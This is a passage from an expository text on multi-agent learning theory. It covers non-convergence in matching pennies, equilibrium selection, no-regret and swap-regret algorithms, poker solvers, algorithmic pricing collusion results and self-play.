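After 63 rounds the players have gone once round the equilibrium and ended up further from it than they began. If $x$ and $y$ are the distances of $p$ and $q$ from one half and $h$ is the step size, here 0.1, the squared distance from equilibrium after a round is

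$$(x + hy)^2 + (y - hx)^2 = (1 + h^2)(x^2 + y^2).$$

It grows by 1% every round. A smaller $h$ slows the growth but cannot reverse it, and in the limit of infinitely small steps the players circle forever at a constant distance.

This does not show up in the rewards. Over the 200 rounds player 1 earns −0.002 a round on average, very close to the 0 it would earn at equilibrium. The average policies are also close to equilibrium, at 0.512 for player 1 and 0.501 for player 2. This happens because player 1's probability changes each round by a tenth of $q - \tfrac12$, and its net change can never exceed 1, so over $T$ rounds the average of $q$ must lie within $10/T$ of one half. The argument holds until the spiral reaches a probability of 0 or 1 and the rule needs a cap.

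Other learning rules show the same difference between the average and the current policy. In fictitious play, each player best responds to the frequencies of the other's past actions. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these frequencies converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. When Garrido-Merchán ran fictitious play on matching pennies for 20,000 rounds, each player showed heads 50.25% of the time. But in every round each player's policy was to show one particular side with certainty, so an opponent who knew the policy would have won every time.

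Exploitability, the amount that a best-responding opponent can win beyond the value of the game, measures the difference. In the worked example, an opponent can win 0.478 a round from player 2's policy after round 200, but only about 0.003 from its average policy. A developer who relies on the reward curve and releases the latest policy will release the more exploitable of the two.

Look-ahead is one way to make the current policy converge. Each player works out where a trial step would take both players, finds the adjustment it should make from there, and applies that adjustment to its current policy. In matching pennies, the distance from equilibrium then shrinks by about 0.5% a round, falling from 0.1 to 0.037 after 200 rounds. Munos and colleagues' blending has a similar effect because it pulls the policies inwards as they circle.

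In larger games, learning can become chaotic, so that tiny differences at the start lead to completely different play later. Czechowski and Piliouras (2022), in *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning*, study a family of rules that favour actions with high cumulative payoffs while keeping some randomness. Such rules can produce chaos with just two players and three actions each. They prove that play does nothing more complicated in the long run than cycle regularly if every player has two actions and only one other player affects each player's payoff. Under further conditions on the payoffs, the players' combined average reward is at least as high as in the worst Nash equilibrium, whether or not play settles.

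Guarantees about averages allow almost any behaviour from day to day. This hardly matters for a poker program, because it can store its average policy and play that. It matters more in a market, because customers pay the current price rather than the average.

### What no learning rule can guarantee

Look-ahead works in matching pennies, and researchers have long hoped for a rule that reaches an equilibrium in every game. Several theorems limit what such a rule can achieve, but each applies only under conditions that summaries often omit.

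In 2003 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied uncoupled rules, in which an agent's adjustments may depend on its own payoffs and on what the others do, but not on the others' payoffs. Sellers usually face this limit because they can see a rival's price but not its costs. In Garrido-Merchán's restatement of their theorem, there are families of closely similar games, each with exactly one Nash equilibrium, for which no uncoupled rule reaches the equilibrium in every game. The theorem covers rules that run in continuous time, adjust smoothly, use no randomness and respond only to the current policies. It also requires the equilibrium to be stable under the rule in a fairly strong sense. The obstacle is that no agent alone knows enough to compute the equilibrium, although the agents together do.

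Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2006 that memory and random choice can help uncoupled rules reach some equilibria. In any game that has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, an uncoupled rule with two rounds of memory and some random choice can reach such an equilibrium with probability 1. No uncoupled rule that remembers only the last round can do this in every such game. If the equilibrium requires randomising, no uncoupled rule with a finite memory makes the agents' probabilities converge in every game.

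Random search helps by interrupting the cycle of agents adapting to one another. In a method called regret testing, an agent keeps its policy if it did nearly as well as the best possible reply and otherwise draws a new one at random. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues, 2024) proves that in every finite one-shot game, from every starting point, some sequence of policy changes leads to an equilibrium even if satisfied agents never change their policies. The proof constructs this sequence by first making more agents dissatisfied, so that more of them are free to change. Random search may still take an impractically long time to find such a sequence.

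Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* that, even if every agent knows all the payoffs, there is a game in which no continuous, deterministic and memoryless rule converges to the Nash equilibria from all starting points. Their game is a two-player variant of rock, paper, scissors with three actions for each player. Its equilibria form a closed loop in the space of all pairs of policies. Because that space has no hole, a continuous rule cannot bring every point in it to the loop. The remaining points end up in a cycle or at rest somewhere that is not an equilibrium.

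Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), two of whom also worked on the earlier proof, call the counterexample "somewhat unsatisfying" in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* for two reasons. The game is degenerate, meaning that numerical coincidences give some policy more equally good replies than it normally would have, and almost any small change to the payoffs removes the coincidence. The proof also uses a demanding definition of convergence, which requires a measure of progress that takes the same value at all equilibria in a connected set. Biggar and colleagues show that the result needs both assumptions. In every nondegenerate game, a simple convergent rule exists, which picks one equilibrium and moves straight toward it.

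The earlier paper partly answers the objection about degeneracy. It shows that no rule can settle on exactly the set of approximate equilibria, in which nobody can gain more than a small fixed amount by switching, in the original game or in any game sufficiently close to it. Milionis and colleagues put the largest amount for which this result holds at about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1.

For ordinary games, though, the difficulty is computation. Finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD, even with two players. A fast method, meaning one whose running time grows only as a power of the game's size, would give a fast method for every problem in the class, and most researchers doubt that one exists. A rule that heads straight for an equilibrium is hard to compute for the same reason. One step of the rule gives a line that contains an equilibrium, and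 Biggar and colleagues show that a computer can quickly find an equilibrium on a given line. So anyone who could compute one step quickly could also find an equilibrium quickly.

Biggar and colleagues conjecture that this is true in general: if agents could quickly compute each step of some rule that converges in every game, then all PPAD problems could be solved quickly, even if the rule took arbitrarily many steps to converge. The conjecture remains open, and they argue that the usual style of proof, which treats the rule as a black box, is unlikely to settle it.

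All these results concern rules that must work in every game, so a particular market could still be easy. The one-period game between the two sellers is very easy, since alternating replies solve it in a few steps.

In a single-agent problem, a Q-learning agent that has the correct Q-values can act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in each state. Martin Zinkevich and colleagues showed in 2005 that this fails in general-sum Markov games, even with only two states and two agents who take turns. They found pairs of games in which each game has only one equilibrium whose policies do not change over time, and the two equilibria have identical Q-values but different policies. No method that computes such a policy from the Q-values alone can therefore be right in both games. In these games an agent must randomise between actions that it values equally. The Q-values show that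 the actions are tied but not how often to choose each one, and those probabilities determine how the other agent will behave.

### When the group does maximise something

In some classes of game, learners do reliably settle. The two sellers' one-period game belongs to one of them because it has a potential. An exact potential is a function $\Phi$ of everybody's actions that changes by the same amount as an agent's own reward whenever that agent alone changes its action:

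$$\Phi(c, z) - \Phi(b, z) = u_i(c, z) - u_i(b, z).$$

Here $u_i$ is agent $i$'s reward, $b$ and $c$ are its actions before and after the change, and $z$ denotes the actions of all the other agents. An ordinal potential, such as the sellers' function, only has to change in the same direction as the agent's reward. If agents change actions one at a time, each to raise its own reward, either kind of potential rises with every change. With finitely many actions, the potential cannot rise for ever, so the changes eventually stop at a Nash equilibrium in which no agent randomises.

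A group of agents maximises nothing if no single function increases whenever one agent changes its strategy to raise its own payoff. No such function can exist if a series of these changes leads back to where it began, as the four switches in matching pennies do.

When a team shares one reward, that reward is always a potential. But the agents can still fail to coordinate if they all change their choices at the same time. Suppose two friends want to meet, each can go to one of two cafés, and today they have chosen different ones. If both switch tomorrow, they miss each other again, and this can continue forever. Garrido-Merchán reports a convergence theorem for Markov potential games as well, in which a potential tracks each agent's whole expected return from every state. In these games, agents that separately adjust their policies toward higher return reach a Nash equilibrium.

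In price competition, a seller's best reply often rises with its rival's price, as it does in the sellers' game. If the sellers take turns choosing their best replies, starting from the joint monopoly price of 1.925, prices fall towards 1.473. If they start from the production cost of 1, prices rise through 1.319, 1.412 and 1.448 towards the same value. When best replies rise in this way, every equilibrium lies between the two limits. Here both limits are 1.473, so that is the only equilibrium price of the one-period game.

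Two-player zero-sum games are a different kind of exception. Matching pennies has no potential, yet average policies converge in it. If a two-player zero-sum game has several equilibria, they all give a player the same expected reward, and a player can use its policy from one against an opponent using a policy from another without reducing that reward. These properties do not extend to three-player zero-sum games, because any two-player game can be made zero-sum by adding a third player who takes no action and whose reward is the negative of the other two players' total. The original game's difficulties all remain.

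### Many equilibria

Even learners that reach an equilibrium may reach a bad one, and this problem is much worse in repeated games. In economics, the folk theorem shows that if agents are patient enough, almost any combination of average rewards the game can produce can result from an equilibrium of the repeated game, provided each agent gets more than the minimum the others could force on it.

For the two sellers, the grim-trigger threat that sustains a price of 1.925 also works at 1.662, where each seller earns 0.293 instead of 0.223. A seller who undercuts gains at most 0.012 once, by charging 1.555, and then loses 0.070 in every later period, so a discount factor above about 0.14 is enough to deter undercutting. Patient sellers can sustain any common price from 1.473 to 1.925 this way, so knowing that two pricing programs have "converged to an equilibrium" tells us almost nothing about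 what customers pay.

The equilibrium that learners reach depends on their learning rule as well as on the rewards. The standard example is the stag hunt. Two hunters each choose to hunt either a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or a hare, which either can catch alone. In Garrido-Merchán's version, a hunter earns the following.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 1 |
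| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. Both hunters prefer the first, but stag is the better choice only for a hunter who thinks the partner will hunt stag with probability above two thirds.

Suppose one hunter at a time reconsiders and chooses an action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta \times \text{reward}}$, a rule called log-linear learning. A larger $\beta$ makes mistakes rarer. With $\beta = 0.5$, both hunt stag 26% of the time and both hunt hare 43% of the time. With $\beta = 2$, the shares are 12% and 85%, and with $\beta = 10$, both hunt hare 99.995% of the time. So as mistakes become rarer, these learners settle on the equilibrium worth 3, although one worth 4 is available.

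This happens because a hunter who abandons the stag by mistake loses 1, while one who abandons the hare loses 2, and under this rule the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the loss. The pair therefore leaves the good equilibrium much more easily than the bad one. The potential $\Phi$ of this game is −1 when both hunt stag, −2 when they split and 0 when both hunt hare, and the long-run share of each combination is proportional to $e^{\beta\Phi}$. In the long run, the common function the hunters maximise is this potential, not their total reward.

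The long-run behavior can take a very long time to appear, however. With $\beta = 10$, a pair that starts on stag stays there for tens of thousands of revisions on average, and a pair that starts on hare stays for about a billion. In a training run of a few thousand revisions, the outcome would depend on where the pair started.

Designers can choose learning rules that select better outcomes. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) describes an older rule in which each agent is either content or discontent. A content agent repeats its action except for rare experiments, while a discontent agent acts at random. After any change, a higher reward makes an agent more likely to become content. If no group of agents is unaffected by the rest, then as experiments become rarer, play concentrates on the actions with the highest total reward,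 whether or not they form a Nash equilibrium. A related rule selects the Nash equilibrium with the highest total reward. The paper extends such rules to Markov games by applying them separately in each state and replacing immediate rewards with learned Q-values.

In the stag hunt, the first of these rules selects the stag. Of the three prices in the sellers' table, it selects 1.925 for both sellers because their combined profit is highest there, even though each would gain by undercutting the other. A rule that works well for a team of robots would therefore lead competing shops to charge the monopoly price. The guarantee also depends on every agent following the rule. The owner of a robot team can ensure this, but a single shop can't make its competitors follow the rule.

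### What multi-agent learning is for

In 2007 Yoav Shoham, Rob Powers and Trond Grenager published *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* They complained that researchers kept proving that algorithms converge to Nash equilibria without explaining why anyone should want that. The complaint still holds, because a game may have many equilibria, an equilibrium may be bad for everyone, and it describes what happens only if the agents all arrive at the same one.

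Shoham and colleagues distinguished five purposes of multi-agent learning that researchers had conflated. The first is to compute an equilibrium quickly and accurately. The second is to describe how people or animals learn, and models built for this should be compared with data. The third is to find which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another, so that no agent would gain by adopting a different rule. The fourth is to have a team of agents, such as robots, achieve a common goal. The fifth is to have a single program earn as much as possible against other people's programs. Peter Stone replied in the same year that game theory is a useful framework for only part of multi-agent learning, and that the open question was how to apply such learning in complicated settings.

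Garrido-Merchán considers the critique still unanswered and concludes from it that developers should name the target before training and measure the result against it. A two-player poker program should have low exploitability. A robot team should come close to what a central planner could achieve, and if its robots will meet unfamiliar partners, developers should test them with robots from separate training runs. For competing firms, he suggests a more modest target based on regret, which is met when no agent could have done better with one fixed action.

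In *Swim till You Sink*, Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024) propose defining a game's outcome as where learning ends up, instead of as a Nash equilibrium. They draw every combination of actions as a point, with an arrow wherever one agent can switch actions without lowering its payoff. A sink equilibrium is a set of points that play can move among but cannot leave. In matching pennies, all four combinations form one sink, so the game's outcome is endless cycling. The stag hunt has two sinks, one with both hunters on stag and the other with both on hare. If the hunters start split, the one hunting stag would gain 2 by switching and the other would gain 1. The paper makes the chance of each switch proportional to its gain, so from a random starting combination, both hunters end on stag with probability 5/12 and on hare with probability 7/12.

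A computer can find these sinks quickly when it has the full table of payoffs, which is an advantage over Nash equilibria. But the odds depend on the assumed starting point and learning rule. In the stag hunt, for example, log-linear learning with rare mistakes puts nearly all the probability on hare. Hakim and colleagues' proposal is more useful to social scientists than to the owner of a program, because it predicts where agents that learn in a certain way will end up, while the owner has to decide how the program should learn when rivals may be using any rule.

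## Minimising regret instead of maximising reward

A program that faces unknown rivals can aim for low regret, a more modest goal than the highest reward. Regret is game theorists' term for how much more the best simple alternative would have earned against the moves the rivals actually made. Some algorithms keep regret low against any rivals, including those that are learning.

### Two kinds of regret

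Suppose an agent plays the same game for $T$ rounds. Write $a_t$ for its action in round $t$, $z_t$ for the actions of all the other agents, and $u(a,z)$ for the agent's reward. External regret compares the agent's average reward with that of the best single action:

$$R^{\text{ext}} = \max_{a}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u(a,z_t)-u(a_t,z_t)\big].$$

Swap regret compares it with the best replacement rule $f$, which names, for each action, an action to play in its place:

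$$R^{\text{swap}} = \max_{f}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u(f(a_t),z_t)-u(a_t,z_t)\big].$$

Swap regret is never smaller than external regret, because a swap rule may replace every action with the same one. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its external regret per round shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, whatever the other agents do, and "no-swap-regret" if the same holds for swap regret.

Rock, paper, scissors shows the difference between external and swap regret. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Suppose two players tie in every round and play each of the three moves a third of the time. Each scores 0. A player who had shown rock throughout would also have averaged 0, winning a third of the rounds, losing a third and tying the rest. The same is true of paper and scissors, so external regret is zero. But whenever the player showed rock, so did the opponent, and paper would have won. Replacing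 only rock with paper would have gained an average of 1/3 a round. Replacing every move with the one that beats it would have gained 1 a round, so swap regret is 1 per round.

### Multiplicative weights

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that a program cannot guarantee low regret without randomising. This rules out the obvious method of playing whichever action has the best total so far. In rock, paper, scissors, an opponent who can predict the program's next move wins every round, so the program earns −1 each time. The rewards for rock, paper and scissors add up to zero in each round, so at least one of them, played every round, would have earned 0 or more overall. The program's regret is therefore at least 1 per round on average, however long it plays.

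Multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge, gives each action a weight that grows with the rewards the action would have earned, and plays each action with a probability proportional to its weight. All weights start at 1. If rewards run from 0 to $h$, the update after each round is

$$w_{t+1}(a) = w_t(a)\,(1+\epsilon)^{u(a,z_t)/h},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the learning rate. The update covers the actions the agent did not play as well, because an agent who sees the opponent's move can work out what each of them would have earned.

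In rock, paper, scissors, adding 1 to every reward makes rewards run from 0 to 2. With $\epsilon = 1$, the winning move's weight doubles after each round, the tying move's weight grows by a factor of 1.41, and the losing move's weight stays the same. Suppose the opponent plays rock, rock and scissors. The last column gives expected rewards on the original scale.

| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Opponent plays | Expected reward |
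|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | rock | 0 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.453 | 0.227 | rock | 0.227 |
| 3 | 0.286 | 0.571 | 0.143 | scissors | −0.286 |
| 4 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.150 | | |

After the opponent plays rock twice, the weights on rock, paper and scissors are 2, 4 and 1, so the program plays paper with probability 4/7 in the third round, when the opponent switches to scissors. Its expected total over the three rounds is −0.06. Always playing rock or always playing paper would have scored 1, so regret is about 0.35 a round.

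Three rounds are too few for the method to show its worth. With $k$ actions and $\epsilon = \sqrt{(\ln k)/T}$, Hartline's review gives the bound

$$\text{expected external regret per round} \;\le\; 2h\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{T}}.$$

For rock, paper, scissors this is 0.042 after 10,000 rounds. The number of actions enters only through its logarithm, so adding many more actions raises the value only slightly.

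Unlike the convergence guarantee for Q-learning, this bound holds however the opponents behave. They can change their policies every round, act irrationally, or know the algorithm and its whole history. The only requirement is that they choose their moves before seeing the program's current random draw.

The bound requires the agent to know what every action would have earned, but a shop often sees only its sales at the price it charged. It can then divide the reward it receives by the probability of choosing that price, and record 0 for all other prices. If the shop charges a price 20% of the time and earns 0.3 when it does, it records 1.5 each time, so the recorded values average 0.3 over all rounds. The shop must also try a random price now and then. Hartline quotes a bound of $2.63h\sqrt{(k \ln k)/T}$ for this setting. With 15 prices, the shop needs about 26 times as many rounds to get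 the same guarantee as a shop that knows what every price would have earned.

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2007 how to turn a no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one. The program runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each action. The copy for rock learns what would have done better in the rounds when the program plays rock. The program sets its overall probabilities so that it is as likely to consult a copy as to play that copy's action. Swap regret per round is then at most about $2h\sqrt{(k\ln k)/T}$.

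### When everyone has low regret

A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of the players' actions. The players know the distribution, and a mediator draws a combination from it at random and privately suggests to each player its part. No player who has heard its suggestion can gain by doing something else if the others follow theirs. Traffic lights are the usual example. A driver who sees green expects the cross traffic to stop, so going is best, and a driver who sees red is better off waiting. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player must choose before hearing the suggestion whether to follow it or commit to one fixed action, and no fixed action does better on average than following.

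If every agent has low external regret, the record of their play is approximately a coarse correlated equilibrium. The mediator can pick one of the $T$ past rounds at random and suggest to each agent the action it took in that round. An agent that follows the suggestions earns its past average reward, while one that commits to action $a$ earns what $a$ would have averaged against the others' past actions. The gain from committing is the agent's regret for not having played $a$ throughout, so no agent can gain much by committing when every agent's regret is low.

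An agent that hears the suggestion before deciding can respond to each one separately, which amounts to choosing a replacement rule. The most it can gain this way is its swap regret, so low swap regret for everyone gives a correlated equilibrium. The players who always tie are therefore in a coarse correlated equilibrium but not in a correlated one. Garrido-Merchán warns that researchers often say no-regret self-play reaches correlated equilibria when it reaches only coarse ones.

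These results describe the whole record of play, while the agents' current policies may keep cycling. In a two-player zero-sum game, the record is enough to find a near-equilibrium policy for each player when regret is low. If both players have external regret of at most $r$, a best-responding opponent can win at most $2r$ a round more than the value of the game against either player's average policy. Hartline writes that the Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria of such games coincide. This is right for the players' expected rewards, and a player's average policy from any of these equilibria is also a Nash equilibrium policy. It isn't right for the joint record. The players who always tie each have the equal mixture as their average policy, but they don't randomise independently, as a Nash equilibrium requires.

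### Poker and Markov games

In a game with many steps, the natural alternatives to compare are complete policies, but there are too many to list. A pricing program that chooses among 15 prices in each of 225 states has $15^{225}$ deterministic policies. This increases the regret bound only slightly, because the bound depends on the logarithm of that number, which is about 609. But no computer could store a weight for every policy.

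Martin Zinkevich, Michael Bowling and colleagues solved this problem for poker in 2007 with counterfactual regret minimisation. Their method adds up regret separately at each decision point, defined by the player's own cards and the betting so far. It weights the rewards there by the probability that the deal and the opponent's policy lead to that point, but leaves out the probability of the player's own earlier choices, so the program keeps learning about situations it currently avoids.

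A poker game with three cards shows the calculation. Two players each put in 1 and receive a jack, queen or king, and the first player may then bet 1 more. Suppose the second player holds the queen and faces a bet, and the first player always bets with the king and bets half the time with the jack. Each of the two possible deals has probability 1/6. Calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king, so its weighted value is $\tfrac16 \times \tfrac12 \times 2 - \tfrac16 \times 2 = -0.167$. Folding loses 1 either way, for a weighted value of −0.25. If the program calls half the time, it gets −0.208, and its regret for not calling rises by 0.042. It then chooses actions in proportion to their accumulated positive regret, and repeats this at every decision point over many rounds of self-play.

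Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall external regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the separate decision points, provided players never forget what they have seen or done. Reducing regret at every decision point therefore brings the players' average policies closer to a Nash equilibrium in two-player poker, which is zero-sum. In 2015 Bowling and colleagues used a faster variant to solve two-player limit Texas hold'em for practical purposes. Even a perfect opponent would win, on average, less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the game's two forced bets) per hand against their policy. Variants of the method also helped the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019, although they are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium there.

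Some of this also holds in Markov games that end after a fixed number of steps. Chi Jin and colleagues showed in 2021 that agents who each run a no-regret method in every state, without seeing one another's actions, can reach a coarse correlated equilibrium. To play it afterwards, they need a shared source of random numbers. A computer can find a coarse correlated equilibrium quickly in one-round games, but Constantinos Daskalakis, Noah Golowich and Kaiqing Zhang showed in 2022 that in games with no fixed end, it is PPAD-hard to find even an approximate one in which behaviour depends only on the current state.

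The guarantee against arbitrary opponents does not carry over in general. Yi Tian and colleagues showed in 2021 that if an agent cannot see its opponents' actions, the number of episodes it needs to achieve low regret against the best policy in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. They did find an algorithm that achieves low regret against a weaker target, the reward the agent could secure against the worst possible opponent.

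Minimising regret also makes less sense when opponents react. Suppose one of the two sellers with logit demand faces a rival playing grim trigger, which punishes any departure from a price of 1.925 forever. A seller who stays at that price has a regret of 0.074 a round for not charging 1.662, because regret is calculated with the rival's prices held fixed. But undercutting would lower the seller's profit in every later round. A no-regret program must sooner or later undercut, which helps customers but lowers its owner's profit. In 2012, Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proposed policy regret, which takes the opponent's reactions into account. No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent, because a single early mistake may bring permanent punishment.

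### High prices without regret

Low regret for each agent does not guarantee a good outcome for the group. In the stag hunt, two hunters who always hunt hare have no regret of either kind, but each earns 3 when they could each earn 4 if both hunted stag. In a market, sellers' regret also does not measure what customers pay.

High prices can persist without regret in Bertrand competition, a simpler pricing game than the logit one. Two sellers have no costs, customers will pay up to 1, and the cheaper seller serves everyone, with ties split equally. Each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other, so in a one-period Nash equilibrium the price is close to zero.

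Suppose both sellers charge the same price each day, and this common price varies from day to day. The chance that it is at least $p$ is $1/(ep)$ for every $p$ between $1/e$ (about 0.37) and 1. The average price is then $2/e$, or 0.74, and each seller earns half of that, $1/e$. A seller who had instead charged a constant price $p$ in that range would have served all the customers whenever the common price was higher, and earned at most $p \times 1/(ep) = 1/e$. So neither seller has external regret. But like the players who always tie, each would gain from a replacement rule. Charging slightly less than the common price every day would take the whole market and nearly double the seller's profit.

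*Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that two sellers with equal costs can sustain high profits in this way for any demand curve where demand never rises with price. The proof guarantees each seller only $1/(4e^2)$, or 3.4%, of the monopoly profit. In computations for constant, linear, quadratic and exponential demand, the best such equilibrium gives each seller roughly $1/e$, or 37%, of it. If both sellers have low swap regret, however, neither can earn more than the profit from a price one step above cost.

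The danger shrinks quickly as more sellers enter. Extending the argument about the common price to $n$ sellers gives an upper bound of $n e^{1-n}$ on the average price, which is 0.41 for three sellers, 0.20 for four and 0.09 for five. Maiti and colleagues prove that the decline is exponential for every such demand curve.

These results show that some no-regret programs can keep prices high, but they don't establish that ordinary ones will. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) study mean-based algorithms, such as multiplicative weights, which rarely choose an action whose average past payoff is clearly worse than another's. If both sellers in the Bertrand game use such algorithms, prices end up competitive. However, the proof's upper bound on the number of rounds this takes grows like $k^{3k}$, where $k$ is the number of possible prices.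 For 20 prices, the bound exceeds $10^{78}$.

### Exploiting a learner

An opponent who knows that a program minimises regret can use that knowledge to choose its own policy. Its benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a leader can earn by publicly committing to a policy, possibly a random one, when the other player then best responds. This value is at least as high as the leader's reward in any Nash equilibrium. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that an opponent can earn almost this value per round against any no-regret learner, provided none of the learner's actions is redundant. The opponent plays the leader's policy every round, and the learner learns to respond to it.

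An opponent can sometimes earn much more against mean-based learners. In Hartline's example, the opponent, called the leader, chooses up or down, and the learner chooses left, middle or right. Each cell shows the leader's reward and then the learner's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader wants to choose down while the learner chooses right, but a learner who expects down prefers middle. No fixed mixture of up and down earns the leader more than 0.

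Suppose instead the leader plays up for 100 rounds and then down for 100 rounds, against a learner who always picks the action with the best past total. The learner starts with left, which builds a total of 10 while middle falls to −100. After the leader switches to down, left loses its lead in 10 rounds. The learner then plays right for the remaining 90 rounds, because middle's total is still lower after its early losses. The leader earns 180, or 0.9 a round. Multiplicative weights shifts more gradually, but the same strategy works against it over a long game.

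The learner earns 0 in total, the same as the best constant action would have earned, so its external regret is zero. Its swap regret is 0.45 a round, because middle would have earned 1 in each of the 90 rounds in which the learner played right. A no-swap-regret learner keeps a separate tally for those rounds and soon switches to middle. Deng and colleagues prove that no opponent can earn more than the Stackelberg value per round against such a learner in the long run. The same limit applies to any no-regret learner that is in a zero-sum game or has only two actions.

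The leader's guarantee weakens when there are several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) describes a game with two no-regret learners in which the leader earns less than the Stackelberg value. The leader can still secure what it would get if the learners responded with a correlated equilibrium.

### Static pricing against a learner

In a pricing game, the leader and the learner can both gain at the customers' expense. Suppose one seller in the Bertrand game runs any no-regret algorithm, and the other, the leader, independently draws a price uniformly between 0 and 1 every day. If the learner charges $p$, it wins the market with probability $1-p$ and earns $p(1-p)$ on average, so it learns to charge about 0.5 and earns 0.25. The leader wins whenever its own price is below 0.5, and earns 0.125 on average. Customers pay 0.375 on average instead of almost nothing.

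The random seller can do better by using the distribution from the earlier example, in which the chance that the price is at least $p$ is $1/(ep)$. Every price from 0.37 to just below 1 then earns the learner the same amount, and a tiny adjustment makes the top of that range the most profitable. Each seller earns about 0.37, and customers again pay 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed values close to these for up to 200 possible prices, although their proofs guarantee much smaller amounts. They prove similar results for logit demand when customers are sensitive enough to price differences.

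High prices last here without threats and without either seller failing to maximise its own profit, which are economists' two usual explanations. The random seller draws its prices from a distribution that doesn't depend on its rival's prices, so they cannot contain a threat. If the learner has no swap regret and the random seller uses the best such distribution, neither can gain more than a negligible amount per round by switching to any other algorithm. Whether this counts as collusion depends partly on the definition. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) distinguishes supracompetitive pricing in general from the narrower case in which several firms' behaviour jointly sustains it.

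A no-swap-regret program does not prevent this outcome, because the Stackelberg value is high here. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) describes playing the leader's policy every round as the best long-run response to any no-swap-regret learner. Having no swap regret protects the learner from manipulation, but it does not protect the learner's customers.

### How far the replies go

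Hartline, who favours swap regret as a standard for regulators, can answer that the randomising seller is at fault. It has high swap regret, since on days when it charged close to 1 it would have earned more by charging less. If both sellers meet the standard, prices fall. Maiti and colleagues confirm that one no-swap-regret seller out of two may not be enough. But they also show that in markets with three or more sellers, two no-swap-regret sellers bring prices down to about cost, as long as the others keep their external regret low.

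Low swap regret constrains prices less when sellers' costs differ. Two no-swap-regret sellers drive the higher-cost seller's profit to zero, but the price they reach depends on details such as the learning rate. Maiti and colleagues ran pairs of such programs for 10 million rounds, with one seller's cost set to 0 and the other's to either 0.5 or 1. When the higher cost was 0.5, the most common price was close to 0.5, as expected if the zero-cost seller just undercuts its rival's cost. When the higher cost was 1, the most common price was about 0.8, and it rose or fell when they changed one seller's learning rate.

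A seller may also want a no-regret program because it can earn more when others charge high prices. Suppose ten sellers all charge 1 regardless of what the others do, so each earns 0.1. If one switches to a no-regret program, it learns to charge just under 1 and takes nearly the whole market. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) proves more generally that a no-regret seller gets a share of the total welfare that does not shrink as the number of sellers grows. The incentive to abandon a high price is therefore strongest when many sellers share the proceeds.

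Even if every agent has low swap regret, play need not come close to a Nash equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a suggested action, and the suggestions can be useful, as a traffic light is to drivers, who do better by obeying it than by always going or always stopping. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, ask whether learners can reach a correlated equilibrium in which the suggestions are worth nothing, because each player has a fixed action that does equally well. A computer can find such an equilibrium quickly from the table of payoffs. But learners can fail to reach one if a no-swap-regret learner faces an opponent that shifts its probabilities gradually when one action does slightly worse than another. For any such learner and any length of play, there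 is a game in which their record of play stays well away from all these equilibria, including every Nash equilibrium. Competing programs that learn well may therefore coordinate through their own past behaviour, even though nobody designed them to.

Many real pricing programs have no regret guarantee, because they estimate demand from their own prices and sales and ignore those of their rivals. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies two such sellers, who face noisy demand and experiment less over time, at a rate that would suit a monopolist. In one example, the same programs ended near the competitive price of 1.56 in one run, near the joint-profit-maximising price of 2.08 in another, and between the two in a third.

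However, the high prices are not stable. Wu and Zeevi measure regret against a seller who always responds optimally to its rivals' actual prices. When one seller experiments much more than the rest, its regret per period shrinks to zero, while the others generally keep losing money. Each seller therefore has a reason to experiment more. If they all keep experimenting at a constant rate, prices become competitive, but they keep losing revenue to the experiments. A seller who includes rivals' prices in its demand estimates avoids that cost and earns more than those who don't, whichever method the others use.

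## Training against a population of opponents

A low-regret algorithm doesn't need to predict its opponents, but a neural network learning a complicated game needs an opponent to practise against. The easiest one to find is a copy of itself. In self-play, an agent trains until it beats its latest version, and the new version then becomes the opponent. This works if beating the latest version means improving in general, which is true of some games but far from true of others.

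### Where self-play goes round in circles

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call a game transitive if every agent has a rating $f$ and the result of a match is the difference between the two ratings:

$$\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w).$$

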